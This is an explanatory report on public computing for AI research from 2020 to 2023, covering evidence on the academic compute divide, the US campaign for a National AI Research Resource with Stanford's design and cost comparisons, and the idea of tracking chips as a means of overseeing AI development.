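# Public Computing for AI Research, 2020–2023: the US National AI Research Resource, the UK Future of Compute Review, and Compute as a Means of Oversight

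## Two views of computing power in AI policy

In AI policy, compute means the computing power used to train, run or study AI systems. It became a subject of public policy in its own right around 2020. University researchers in the United States and the United Kingdom had come to need machines that only large companies could afford, and between 2020 and 2023 both countries planned shared ones: the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) in the United States and the AI Research Resource (AIRR) in the United Kingdom. Over the same years, researchers who worried about dangerous AI came to see the scarcity of these machines as useful, because if the most powerful systems require rare and bulky hardware, a government can find out who is building them by locating that hardware.

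### What a model consumes

A modern AI model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers. In training, a computer feeds the model data, measures how far its output is from the target, and adjusts the numbers slightly to bring the next attempt closer. It repeats this over enormous quantities of text or images, and almost all of the work is multiplication and addition. Running the finished model on a new question, called inference, uses the same sort of arithmetic but far less of it. One copy of a large model may need only a few dozen chips, while training a frontier model (one at or near the highest general capability of its time) takes tens of thousands. But inference is repeated for every question from every user. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper by nineteen researchers from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, Sastry, Heim and colleagues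 (2024) concluded that most AI compute already went to inference.

Ordinary processors handle this arithmetic slowly because they do only a few calculations at a time. An accelerator is a chip built for the parallel arithmetic of AI, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), a type of chip first designed to draw images on screens. Accelerators are expensive. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research organisation Epoch AI, the release price of the flagship model from Nvidia, the leading designer, rose from $5,700 in 2016 to $34,000 for the H100 in 2022.

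The basic unit of compute is the operation, a single addition or multiplication. A training run uses a total number of operations, while a chip, or a cluster of chips wired to work as one machine, has a speed in operations per second. Budget planners tend to count chip-hours (one accelerator working for one hour) and then money.

A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days, on a cluster that performs 10²⁰ operations per second. If each accelerator sustains 10¹⁵ operations per second, a round figure assumed here, the cluster has 100,000 accelerators and the run uses about 28 million chip-hours. At $34,000 each, the accelerators cost $3.4 billion. Spread over four years of constant use, that is about $1 per chip-hour, so the run accounts for about $27 million of the purchase price, not counting electricity, networking, buildings and staff.

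The difference between $27 million and $3.4 billion largely explains why most AI developers rent. It also means that "the cost of training a model" can refer to either of two sums, one more than a hundred times the other. This matters when a government announces a budget for computing. Total spending at the leading companies has since exceeded both figures. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts spending on compute and infrastructure by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023.

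### Why training compute grew so fast

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) estimated the training compute of 123 milestone systems going back to 1952. Training compute doubled roughly every 20 months until about 2010, roughly in line with improvements in chips, and about every six months after that.

Better chips account for only a small part of the growth in training compute. Sastry and colleagues estimate that computation per dollar doubles every two to two and a half years. At that rate, a dollar buys 16 to 32 times as much computation after a decade, whereas training compute that doubles every six months grows about a millionfold. Most of the difference had to come from spending more money on larger clusters and longer runs.

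Developers spent the money because it worked. Around 2010 to 2012 researchers began training neural networks on GPUs and found that they could make the networks much larger. Later work showed that a model's average error on its training task falls smoothly as compute, data and model size grow, a regularity that researchers call scaling laws. A company could therefore forecast, at least roughly, what a bigger budget would buy. (The forecast covers the average error. Particular skills, such as getting a sum exactly right, can arrive suddenly.)

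Sevilla and colleagues also saw a break in late 2015, when companies began building models that used 10 to 100 times more compute than the trend predicted, starting with AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. They presumed that corporate budgets explained the jump, but they had fewer than twenty such models and said they were not confident in treating them as a separate trend. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months.

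### Scarcity as a barrier to research

Compute is harder to share than published algorithms or datasets, which anyone can copy at almost no cost, because an accelerator that is busy with one job cannot do another. For this reason, Sastry and colleagues doubted that "open access" to compute was a coherent idea. Somebody has to pay for each hour and decide who gets it, and in a market the hours go to whoever can bid most. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, even companies with budgets in the billions were waiting months or years for large orders.

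The result is a compute divide, the gap in computing power between large companies and everyone else who does AI research. Those who hold the access view want governments to close this divide, or at least narrow it. They object to it partly because it is unfair, but their more interesting argument is that it limits what people can learn, since researchers without a large cluster cannot run some experiments. Sastry and colleagues give the disparity as one reason many computer science professors have taken full-time or part-time jobs in industry. That leaves fewer people to train PhD students, and it may reduce research on questions with no commercial payoff.

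Access to computing power also affects who can check companies' claims. Suppose a company reports that a change in training made its model safer. An outsider with the model's weights and a modest number of chips can test how the model behaves. To find out whether the change caused that behaviour, the outsider may have to train comparable models with and without it, which takes much more compute. Sastry and colleagues note that the first groups to reproduce GPT-3, the language model OpenAI announced in 2020, either had a lot of compute of their own or had received large grants from organisations that did.

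The argument that scarce compute shuts outsiders out of AI research is strongest for research on the largest models, and for claims about how those models come to be the way they are. It does not hold for the field as a whole. Some specialised systems perform impressively on far less compute than frontier models use. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, came out of work that used about as much data and compute as earlier work had. Extra chips are also of little use to a department without people who know how to run them.

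Small firms and public bodies also face a concentrated market for rented computing, which Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate outside China. Most major developers of large models are subsidiaries or partners of these three companies, so a start-up may be renting its machines from a competitor's owner. A government can build its own computers for researchers or give them credits to spend with existing cloud companies. Credits are quicker, since the data centres and expertise already exist, but the money goes to the largest providers and can strengthen their position.

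### Scarcity as a means of oversight

Compute governance means using control over, or knowledge of, computing power to oversee AI development. Regulators usually oversee a product's sale or use. Sastry and colleagues thought this would be inadequate for the most dangerous AI systems, because a trained model can be stolen or published, and copies can run on relatively little hardware, so no regulator could hope to find them all. On this argument, governments must also oversee training, which requires something about training that they can track.

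Tracking people is a poor way to oversee AI, because talent is hard to measure and civil liberties rightly limit how closely a state may follow researchers. Tracking ideas and data is worse, because they leak. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. The remaining option is to track computing hardware.

The argument for compute as a means of oversight starts with the supply chain. A handful of companies design accelerators, and Nvidia's chips made up over 66 per cent of the AI computing capacity in use by late 2025, according to Epoch AI. Nearly all the designers, including Nvidia, have their chips made by TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can build. A government with influence over any of these firms can influence who gets advanced chips anywhere. New suppliers cannot appear quickly,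 because the lithography machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

Chips are also hard to hide in large numbers. At about 1,000 watts each, the 100,000 accelerators in the worked example would draw 100 megawatts before any cooling. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimated that the leading AI supercomputer of March 2025, xAI's Colossus, held about $7 billion of hardware and needed about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households. An installation like that needs permits, a grid connection and a very large building, all of which leave traces. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only around 140 data centres had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023.

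The machines are also easy to count. An inspector who knows how many chips a cluster has and how fast they are can use the same arithmetic as in the example above to work out how long the cluster would take to complete a training run of a given size.

Finally, a chip that one party is using is unavailable to others. Whoever holds the chip can refuse a customer or, in the crudest case, switch it off, whereas nobody can block access to an algorithm once it is public.

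Together, these features would let a government see the largest projects and, if it chose, limit them. It could keep a register of chips, require cloud companies to report their biggest customers, or require a licence for large amounts of compute. Sastry and colleagues recommended leaving small-scale computing alone, and they disagreed among themselves about which measures were desirable.

The first large application was a US export rule that took effect in stages during October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), the Commerce Department office that controls sensitive exports, required a licence to send advanced AI chips, computers containing them and certain chipmaking equipment to China, with a presumption that it would refuse most requests. Its stated reasons were China's military modernisation, including nuclear weapons development, and surveillance that violates human rights.

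Each step of the argument has weak points, and some have grown weaker. Chips can be smuggled. Epoch AI estimates that computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s had reached China illicitly by the end of 2025, and its median estimate would be roughly a third of the country's total. A data centre can be seen from the air, but this does not show what work is done inside, and most large data centres mainly hold general-purpose hardware. A regulator needs the owner's help to learn what customers are computing, which raises privacy problems. Monitoring the best-known developers would not cover the whole field either. Epoch AI thinks frontier companies probably use less than half of AI compute, although their share may rise considerably within a few years.

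A deeper difficulty is that the link between compute and danger weakens as better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), a news report on a post by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set new performance records. Kaplan concluded that training compute is no longer a sufficient indicator of what a model can do. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues had already called it only a high-level proxy for capability. A government that counts chips can still identify who is able to carry out the largest training runs, but it learns less than it once did about which models deserve the most attention.

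### The question for the public plans

The access view and the oversight view both start from the fact that a small number of companies hold most of the compute. This concentration harms university researchers but helps regulators, since three cloud companies are easier to inspect than hundreds of laboratories. Supporters of compute governance recognised this tension, and Sastry and colleagues list the centralisation of power among its risks. Critics objected that licences for large-scale compute would raise barriers to competition.

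A public computer for AI research falls between the two views. It gives more people access to accelerators, and it lets a public body decide who may use them and on what terms. The question for each of the American and British plans is therefore whether wider access and closer oversight helped each other, hindered each other, or applied to machines so different in size that they had little effect on each other.

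## How large the computing gap was

In 2020 the evidence for a compute divide was mostly anecdotal. Journalists had described one, but nobody had checked systematically whether AI research was moving towards the organisations with the most computing power. Several groups then tried to do so by counting papers, models and chips. One group asked researchers what held up their work, and most said a lack of people held them back more than a lack of hardware, which complicated the case for governments buying supercomputers.

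### Papers at the leading conferences

Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, collected 171,394 papers from 57 prestigious computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019. Ten of the conferences were about AI, and the other 47 covered subjects such as software engineering and mobile computing. They counted a paper towards a group, such as the world's 50 top-ranked universities, if at least one author worked there.

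Ahmed and Wahed took 2012 as the dividing line. That year AlexNet, a neural network trained on GPUs, won the ImageNet image-recognition contest, which surprised most of the field. AI researchers soon wanted GPUs in quantity, while most other computer scientists did not, so the 47 non-AI conferences could be used to estimate what would have happened without the change. Using the generalised synthetic control method, Ahmed and Wahed looked for the combination of those conferences that best matched the AI conferences before 2012, projected it to 2019, and compared the projection with what happened.

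The table gives their results in papers per conference per year. The last column divides the credit for each paper among its authors, so a single co-author at a large firm counts for less.

| Group | Average across all 57 conferences | Change at AI conferences after 2012 | Same, with credit divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 large technology firms | 23 | +44 | +22 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | 67 | +40 | +18 |
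| Universities ranked 51–100 | 35 | no clear change | −6 |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | 32 | no clear change | −6 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | 20 | −14 | −12 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | 22 | −6 | −7 |

A negative number means that a group published fewer papers than projected, not necessarily fewer than before. The method accounts for the size of each conference, and the AI conferences were growing fast, so a university group could publish more every year and still fall short.

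The firms published more mostly by writing papers with universities. These joint papers rose by about 41 per conference per year, against 8 for papers by firms alone. Firms' extra collaborations with the top 50 universities outnumbered those with universities ranked 301–500 by about six to one. One way for academics to use a large cluster was therefore to work with someone at a company, but this was possible mainly at elite universities.

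In sensible checks of their design, Ahmed and Wahed found no effect when they applied the method to two software engineering conferences or when they assumed that the shock had come in 2009. With a different university ranking, the top 50's gain fell from 40 papers to 19, and the loss at universities ranked 301–500 was no longer statistically significant. The loss at universities ranked 201–300 remained in every version of the analysis.

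This is fairly good evidence that something favoured big firms and rich universities in AI research after 2012, but much thinner evidence that the cause was compute. Deep learning also raised the value of large private datasets and of the few people who knew how to make the networks work, and Ahmed and Wahed describe both advantages. To isolate the effect of compute, they used OpenAI's estimates of the computing power used to train each year's best-known models. After 2012, firms published more papers as this measure rose, while lower-ranked universities published fewer. But the measure is one number per year, the same for every organisation, so anything else that grew over those years, such as AI researchers' salaries, could produce much the same pattern.

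In a comparison of abstracts from one AI conference, firms wrote more about deep learning, while lower-ranked universities wrote more about computing requirements and older methods that need less computing. Either a shortage of chips or a shortage of people trained in deep learning would explain the difference.

### Who trains the large models

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined about 650 notable models from the collection that Sevilla and colleagues had used to chart the growth of training compute. It classed a model as large if it was in the top quarter for compute among models of its time. Academic laboratories produced around 65 per cent of the large models in the early 2010s and around 10 per cent in the early 2020s. Industry teams working alone produced about 81 per cent in 2022.

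The gap was widest among the largest models. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) released in 2022, industry laboratories working alone made 16 and universities working alone made one. The largest language-type model from an academic-led team was ProtT5-XXL, which works on protein sequences. Its developers had access to supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory but trained it with less than 1 per cent of the compute used for industry's largest model.

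Among ordinary research projects, the gap was far smaller than a hundredfold, though still a real handicap. At the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, teams with industry authors reported hardware about five times as powerful as other teams' hardware.

The "notable" label could bias such a count, because a model can earn it through wide commercial use, which universities seldom achieve. Besiroglu and colleagues therefore left out models that qualified only in that way. They also doubted that money alone explained the gap, since running a large cluster takes engineers whom universities rarely employ, and academics often prefer questions that need less compute.

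According to Besiroglu and colleagues, universities with too little computing power lose their part in developing the largest models, and with it some of their ability to check them. Academics turned to studying models that companies had released. Papers on BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018, more than tripled at NeurIPS between 2019 and 2021. Industry was also less open with its own work. In a sample of 94 NeurIPS papers that presented new models, about 81 per cent of all-academic teams released their code, and the estimated rate for all-industry teams was some 32 percentage points lower. The sample is small, and it measures openness rather than scrutiny. The claim about scrutiny rests on the reasonable argument that academics are freer to publish bad news about a company's model. If that is right, wider access to computing would also help oversight.

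The newest counts are even more lopsided. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the yearly survey by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), lists 95 notable models for 2025. Industry made 87 of them, or 91.6 per cent, academia made one, and five were collaborations between the two. Allen and Taufer (2026) note in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* that industry's share in 2024 was nearly 90 per cent and that academia made none. These figures do not continue the series from 65 to 10 per cent, because they cover all notable models, not just large ones. They also come from a list that Epoch AI compiles by hand, and Stanford HAI warns that the list is not a census.

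### Four GPUs at a time

Allen and Taufer also cite a 2024 survey in which a typical academic could use about four GPUs at a time and 85 per cent of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. The survey, reported in *$100K or 100 Days*, a Brown University paper by Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), used a small convenience sample of 50 respondents at 35 institutions in several countries. About 60 per cent were PhD students. The researchers recruited respondents over three weeks in April 2024 by word of mouth, on Twitter and through academic Slack channels.

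Most of the researchers in the 85 per cent did have computers, which their universities owned. Owning was cheaper than renting. A machine with eight A100s, a common data-centre GPU, cost under $200,000 to buy and about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years. The researchers complained about queues, which could last two or three days, and about clusters that could not join several machines together for one job. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction at three out of five or lower.

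*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also supports the survey's figure of four GPUs. It examined papers on foundation models (large models that others adapt to many tasks) at eight leading conferences from 2022 to 2024, and found that the median accepted paper used four GPUs. The mean was 46, so a few projects used a great many. Four may be somewhat low, because only about one paper in six reported how many GPUs it used, and in Hao and colleagues' own survey, covering 140 papers, 46 per cent had used more GPUs than they had reported.

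An earlier survey of natural language processing researchers, *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), found that access to GPUs was unequal. Of the 229 people who reported how many they could use, 87.8 per cent had only 9.7 per cent of the total.

Khandelwal and colleagues timed short stretches of training on various machines and extrapolated to full runs. They estimated that four A100 GPUs, with careful settings, could train Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, in 18 days. The original training run took 64 GPUs three days. A version with 6.9 billion parameters would take the same four A100s 170 days, which is hard to fit into a doctorate. At the A100's rated speed, they would need about 2,500 years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

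### Compute or talent

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University, surveyed American AI researchers about computing resources in mid-2022. It published the results in April 2023 as *The Main Resource Is the Human*, with Micah Musser as lead author. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) gives a fuller account of the methods.

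CSET compiled a survey list of 27,172 people who had published at leading AI venues and 3,894 people in industry AI jobs. It received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones, a response rate below 2% if it contacted everyone on the list. Two-thirds of those who completed the survey worked at universities.

CSET did not ask people to name their main limit outright. It asked instead about past projects, budgets and changes of plan:

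- Thinking of their most significant recent project, 90 per cent rated talent as very or extremely important to its success, 52 per cent said the same of large amounts of compute, and 51 per cent of unique data.
- If their project's budget doubled, 52 per cent would first hire people. About a fifth would first buy compute, and a similar share would spend on data.
- They had rejected or abandoned projects for want of data or researchers more often than for want of compute.

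Roughly one researcher in five put compute first. Academics and industry researchers reported using similar GPU-hours for their most demanding projects, and similar levels of worry about the future. Most academics did not name compute as a major reason they might leave for industry, which weakens a common argument for public computing.

Three-quarters of respondents, however, had revised a project at least sometimes in the previous two years because they lacked compute. Academics were more likely than industry researchers to say that their compute needs had outgrown their access. When asked what the government could usefully provide, 325 people chose grants, 268 chose compute and 148 chose technical staff.

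The best reply from supporters of wider access is that people choose projects that suit the computing they have. Someone who has given up on training large models will seldom have to reject a project for lack of chips. Gelles and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, and one of their respondents said: "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things." The same respondent added that there were several lifetimes' worth of such projects. AI researchers at a US National Science Foundation workshop likewise described fitting their research agendas to the machines they had (Gil and Jha 2024, *Final Report of the 2024 NSF Workshop on Envisioning National Resources*).

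This reply is plausible, but a survey cannot test it, because the reply would explain why people might not report a constraint equally well whether the constraint was serious or trivial.

The comparison of GPU-hours is imprecise because GPUs differ in speed. By the specifications that Khandelwal and colleagues list, an A100 can do more than four times as much computation per hour as an RTX 3090, a desktop card common in universities. Gelles and colleagues acknowledge that academics may use slower chips. They still used GPU-hours rather than costs because more people could report hours, and because universities often get discounts or use machines they have already paid for.

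The survey's date also matters, because CSET ran it a few months before the release of ChatGPT. In an opinion article, Musser (2023) urged policymakers to consider the whole AI field and not only "a few important but anomalous language models". Hao and colleagues found that the share of papers about foundation models at the eight leading conferences rose from about 2 per cent in 2022 to nearly 35 per cent in 2024. For a public event in May 2023, CSET's *How Important Is Compute to the Future of AI* also described growth in the largest models' computing needs as slowing. Epoch AI's later estimate of fivefold growth a year since 2020 does not support that description.

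Talent and compute are also hard to separate. Gil and Jha describe graduate students who spend their time repairing the laboratory's cluster and updating its software, work that engineers do in a company. A department in that position lacks staff, and it could truthfully report a shortage of either talent or compute.

Even so, the survey remains good evidence that in 2022 most published AI researchers in the United States did not see computing power as their main constraint. Those who did were already heavy users of compute, and heavy users in universities worried most. Gelles and colleagues concluded that a general offer of free compute might go mainly to researchers who already had plenty, and so widen the divide. Usage of existing shared systems gives this warning some support. According to Allen and Taufer, researchers at the most research-intensive American universities made up about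 71 per cent of users of the national machines between 2014 and 2023 and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time.

### Effects on research

As far as anyone can measure, more compute does not reliably lead to better papers. Hao and colleagues found only a modest link between the number of GPUs and citations, though the link was stronger when they measured the chips' total speed. Rejected papers at one conference used somewhat less compute on average than accepted ones, but the two distributions were very similar. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on language-processing papers from 2020 to 2025. Reported GPU capacity rose substantially over those years, mostly because researchers bought newer chips and built medium-sized clusters.

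All of these studies look only at existing papers, so they miss experiments that were too expensive for anyone to run. Khandelwal and colleagues give an example of what may be missed. When OpenAI released CLIP, a model that links images with text, in 2021, researchers attributed much of its success to one feature of the training method. Controlled experiments published in 2023 found that the feature mattered less than they had thought. The correction might have come sooner if more researchers had had access to more compute.

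The direction of research is even harder to determine. Besiroglu and colleagues found that, across 25 subfields of machine learning, the share of papers by purely academic teams fell as words such as "GPU" and "large-scale" became more common in abstracts. The pattern was strongest in language research. This correlation cannot show whether academics were shut out of those subfields or moved to others that interested them more.

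The form of public support may matter as well as the amount. *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026) compared scientific papers by how their authors had obtained computing. Researchers who had received time on shared machines made more use of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, while those who had received cloud credits made less use of them, perhaps because credits can be spent only on one company's platform. This is also a correlation, and researchers who ask for credits may differ from those who ask for machine time.

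None of these studies could compare a research group with the same group given more chips. Groups with large clusters also tend to be better known and to have better-funded students and contacts in industry, any of which could explain their citations. The gap in computing power is well established, because it appears in counts of papers, models and GPUs. Governments that decided to narrow it were relying on a much less tested belief about its effect on science.

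## The campaign for a National Research Cloud, 2020–2021

The American campaign for a public research computer began at Stanford in 2019, before anyone had carefully measured the compute divide. Stanford had a lot of computing power for a university. Stanford HAI's *How to Build a National AI Research Resource* lists it with Google and Microsoft among the institutions with the most money.

John Etchemendy and Fei-Fei Li, the two directors of HAI, Stanford's AI institute, led the campaign. Etchemendy was a former Stanford provost. Li, a computer scientist, had led the creation of ImageNet, the image collection used in the contest that AlexNet won in 2012. In March 2020 they asked the federal government to appoint a task force to plan a National Research Cloud. A cloud is a set of computers that people use over a network, whoever owns them.

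Etchemendy and Li began their post, now online as Stanford HAI's *National AI Research Resource*, by noting that federal grants to universities had paid for the basic research behind the laser, gene sequencing, the internet, GPS and AI itself. They thought this arrangement was at risk because universities lacked compute and data. Google had used nearly $1.5 million of compute to train one chatbot, Meena, and companies and government agencies held most of the large datasets. The cloud would give academics affordable computing, secure access to government data and expert help in using both. Researchers could then search the records of Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, for ways to cut healthcare costs, or forecast crop yields from federal weather data. Etchemendy also told Axios' *Stanford experts call for national resource for AI research* (2020) that someone at a college in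 a state like Kansas had no way to do this kind of work.

HAI had already organised a joint letter to the president and Congress, signed by the presidents and provosts of 22 leading universities, including Stanford. Accounts differ on when it was sent. Etchemendy and Li wrote in a March 2020 post that they were holding it back because university leaders were dealing with the pandemic. VentureBeat's *AWS, Google, and Mozilla back national AI research cloud bill in Congress* (2020) says the universities sent it in 2019, and Stanford's later blueprint says HAI published it in March 2020. The organisers' own post is the best evidence, and the other accounts may confuse the letter with the post or with the collecting of signatures.

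### What Congress ordered

Members of both parties took up the idea within three months. Senators Rob Portman and Martin Heinrich introduced a bill in the Senate, and Representative Anna Eshoo and two colleagues introduced the *National AI Research Resource Task Force Act of 2020* in the House on 4 June. By the end of the month, more than twenty organisations had endorsed the plan. VentureBeat's list includes universities, non-profits such as Mozilla, the cloud providers Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google and IBM, and Nvidia, which sells chips for cloud computing.

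Congress put the proposal into the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which it attached to the annual defence policy bill. The bill became law on 1 January 2021, after Congress overrode President Trump's veto. Section 5106 told the director of the National Science Foundation (NSF), working with the White House science office, to set up a task force of twelve members, four each from government, universities and private organisations. The task force was to propose a roadmap for a National AI Research Resource, but also to investigate its "feasibility and advisability", so it was free, at least on paper, to advise against creating one.

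The roadmap had to cover ownership, governance, computing capacity, security, privacy, civil rights and long-term funding, including partnerships with the private sector. It also had to address the barriers that kept researchers from using good government data. The members had to consult civil rights and disability rights organisations, but Congress reserved no seats for them. Congress also did not mention that some projects on the machines might themselves be dangerous, although the required assessment of "security requirements" could be read to cover this.

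Section 5106 provided no computers and no money to buy any. The wider Act authorised spending on AI research, including $4.8 billion for NSF over five years, but Congress would still have to appropriate the funds, as noted in a *Science* report that Assahifa reposted as *US law sets stage for boost to artificial intelligence research*. The timetable was also slow, allowing 120 days to appoint the task force's members, a year for an interim report and another six months for the final one, or about 22 months in all. The White House named the members, including Li, on 10 June 2021, nearly six weeks after the deadline. Its announcement, *The Biden Administration Launches the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force* (2021), described their task as producing a roadmap to "democratize access" to research tools.

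A small version of the cloud already existed. In 2019 NSF gave $5 million over five years to CloudBank, a pilot that lets NSF grant holders buy computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft or IBM at a discount through one website. Only 150 NSF grantees asked for cloud money that year, 67 of them through the computing directorate, which made more than 2,000 awards. These figures are weak evidence of what researchers wanted, because the number of requests had doubled in five years and researchers who expected a refusal may not have asked. Mike Norman, the head of CloudBank, thought staff who could show scientists how to use a cloud were in shorter supply, which fits the later survey evidence on talent and compute.

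### The security commission's support

The campaign's most powerful supporter in Washington was the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an advisory body that Congress created in 2018. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and its members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. It published its final report in March 2021.

The commission worried most about China. It concluded that the United States could lose its military technical superiority within a decade, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*. It also thought that the consolidation of the AI industry in a few companies threatened American competitiveness, partly by drawing researchers out of universities. In *Accelerating AI Innovation* (2021), the commission asked Congress to double non-defence spending on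 AI research each year, from about $1 billion in 2020 to $32 billion in fiscal 2026. It also wanted a larger network of university AI institutes, with the research resource as part of their equipment.

The cloud was a minor item beside sums like these. The commission's endorsement mattered because it gave the universities' request a national security reason that both parties could support. It also brought in the companies' interests, which critics soon noticed.

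### Stanford's plan for users and data

Congress had left the design open. The fullest proposal for it was *Building a National AI Research Resource*, a white paper that HAI commissioned and published in October 2021. Daniel Ho, Jennifer King, Russell Wald and Christopher Wan wrote it with a class of Stanford graduate students. They disclosed that Stanford had lobbied for the task force, that Wald had built the coalition behind it, and that HAI received money and cloud computing from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They also said that no donor had any part in the work.

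They proposed to open the cloud to anyone with principal investigator status at an American university or college, which roughly means anyone the university certifies to lead a funded research project. Restricting access to AI specialists would have been cheaper, but those specialists are concentrated at the universities that already have the most computing. Because there are nearly 20 million students, they would get access through a professor's project. Federal agency staff could use the cloud if their agency contributed valuable new data.

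Ho and colleagues proposed excluding businesses from the National Research Cloud, at least at first. They accepted that start-ups might benefit, but the United States has more than 31 million small businesses, and a research body would be badly placed to decide which of them counted as researchers. They also thought the underinvestment in AI was not in commercial work.

Ho and colleagues proposed giving every eligible researcher a basic allowance of computing without a grant competition. Those who needed more would apply, and reviewers would judge their proposals on merit. The model came from Canada, where a shared national system gives all qualifying faculty a default share and about 15 per cent of them win more. In 2021 eighty volunteers there reviewed some 650 applications in about five months. Reviewing every request would have taken far more effort, and NSF already needs nearly 240,000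 reviews a year for its ordinary grants.

Ethics review would also depend on what a researcher requested. Researchers using only the basic allowance and public data would face no check in advance, but could lose access after a serious violation. Those asking for extra computing or restricted data would have to submit an ethics impact statement. The reasons were mainly administrative, since large requests were going to a reviewer anyway and nobody could read every proposal. The arrangement still looks like an early form of tiered access, in which more compute brings closer scrutiny.

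Ho and colleagues worked out their tiers for data in the most detail. Federal agencies each set their own terms for sharing records, and researchers often depend on knowing the right official. In one survey, a university negotiator called the process "bureaucratic hot potato". The white paper proposed a single entry point that sorted datasets by risk, borrowing from FedRAMP, the government's security rules for cloud services. FedRAMP requires 125 security controls for low-risk data, 325 for moderate and 421 for high. All registered researchers could use low-risk data. For higher-risk data, they would apply for each project and need approval from a representative of the agency that owned the data. Approval could require citizenship or a security clearance.

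Ho and colleagues advised starting with data that reveals nothing about individuals, such as satellite images, and leaving tax and veterans' records until later. Combining two harmless datasets can make people in them identifiable, and a trained model may reveal information about its training data. The Privacy Act of 1974, which exists partly to stop the government from pooling its records on citizens, was another obstacle. To avoid it, the group recommended that the cloud not be a federal agency. It would start as a contractor-run research centre and later become a public-private partnership, with officials, academics and people from technology companies on its governing body.

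### Renting or owning the machines

The government could pay for researchers to use commercial clouds or build its own machines. Etchemendy told *Science* in January 2021 that a supercomputer centre would be "a huge mistake" because it would be obsolete within a few years, while the cloud companies would keep spending to stay current.

The white paper from his own institute came down somewhere else. Ho and colleagues agreed that renting was quicker, since a new public cluster takes about two years to build, and that AI researchers were used to the commercial software. Renters can also take more or less as demand changes. But an owned machine that is busy most of the time costs much less for each hour of work. They gave several examples:

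- Purdue University found that five years of its own cluster cost less than renting by a factor of 2.7 compared with Amazon, 3.2 with Microsoft and 5.5 with Google.
- Indiana University put about $10.1 million into a supercomputer, against about $24.9 million to reserve the equivalent from Amazon for three years.
- At Virginia Tech the figures were $15.5 million and $136.3 million over five years.
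- The Canadian system estimated that commercial clouds cost four to ten times as much as its own clusters, and 40 times as much for permanent storage.

They then made a comparison at national scale, using Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, as the owned machine. Summit was the world's fastest supercomputer from 2018 to 2020. Its 2014 tender allowed up to $155 million for the machine, up to $15 million for one-off engineering and about $15 million for five years of maintenance. Interest brought the total to about $192 million.

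Summit has 27,648 Nvidia V100 data-centre GPUs, so Ho and colleagues priced the same number of V100s at AWS, which meant renting 3,456 machines with eight GPUs each. They took Amazon's cheapest published plan, extended its three-year price to five years, and subtracted 10 per cent, a discount that one major university had negotiated. They considered two cases, one in which the machines ran constantly and one in which demand rose to a peak for 8.4 hours a day, five days a week, and fell to zero in between.

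| | Summit | AWS, constant use | AWS, fluctuating use |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 GPUs | 27,648 | 27,648 | 27,648 at the peak |
| Cost over five years | about $192 million | about $1.44 billion | about $540 million |
| Multiple of Summit's cost | 1 | 7.5 | 2.8 |

Five years of constant use comes to about 1.2 billion GPU-hours, so an owned GPU costs around 16 cents an hour and a rented one about $1.19. The government would have needed an 88 per cent discount for renting to cost as little as owning.

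Some of the assumptions favour the owned machine. The $192 million leaves out most of the cost of running Summit. Oak Ridge's computing facility asked for $225 million in 2021 alone to operate all its systems. Charging all of that to Summit would overstate its cost, but it gives an upper limit. Over five years it would add about $1.1 billion, for a total of $1.3 billion. Constant renting would still cost slightly more than that, while renting for fluctuating use would cost less than half as much.

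The comparison also assumes that the renter keeps the same chips at the same price for five years. Sastry and colleagues estimate that computation per dollar doubles every two to two and a half years. If rental prices fell at that rate, the average price over the five years would be about half the starting price, and the multiple of 7.5 would fall to just under four. This is the calculation behind Etchemendy's point about obsolescence, but renting would still cost more.

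Other assumptions make renting look cheaper. Ho and colleagues based the fluctuating case on a finding that GPUs used for training sit idle 30 per cent of the time, but they assumed a peak of 42 hours in a 168-hour week, which leaves the GPUs idle for about 75 per cent of it. If the machines were busy 70 per cent of the time, renting would cost about five times as much as Summit, even at the hourly price for constant use. Government security requirements would probably raise commercial prices too.

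The exact multiple therefore can't be determined, but the direction is fairly certain. The university comparisons, though made at a much smaller scale, all agree on it, and their lowest multiple is about two and a half. A shared national machine with a queue of users would also rarely be idle.

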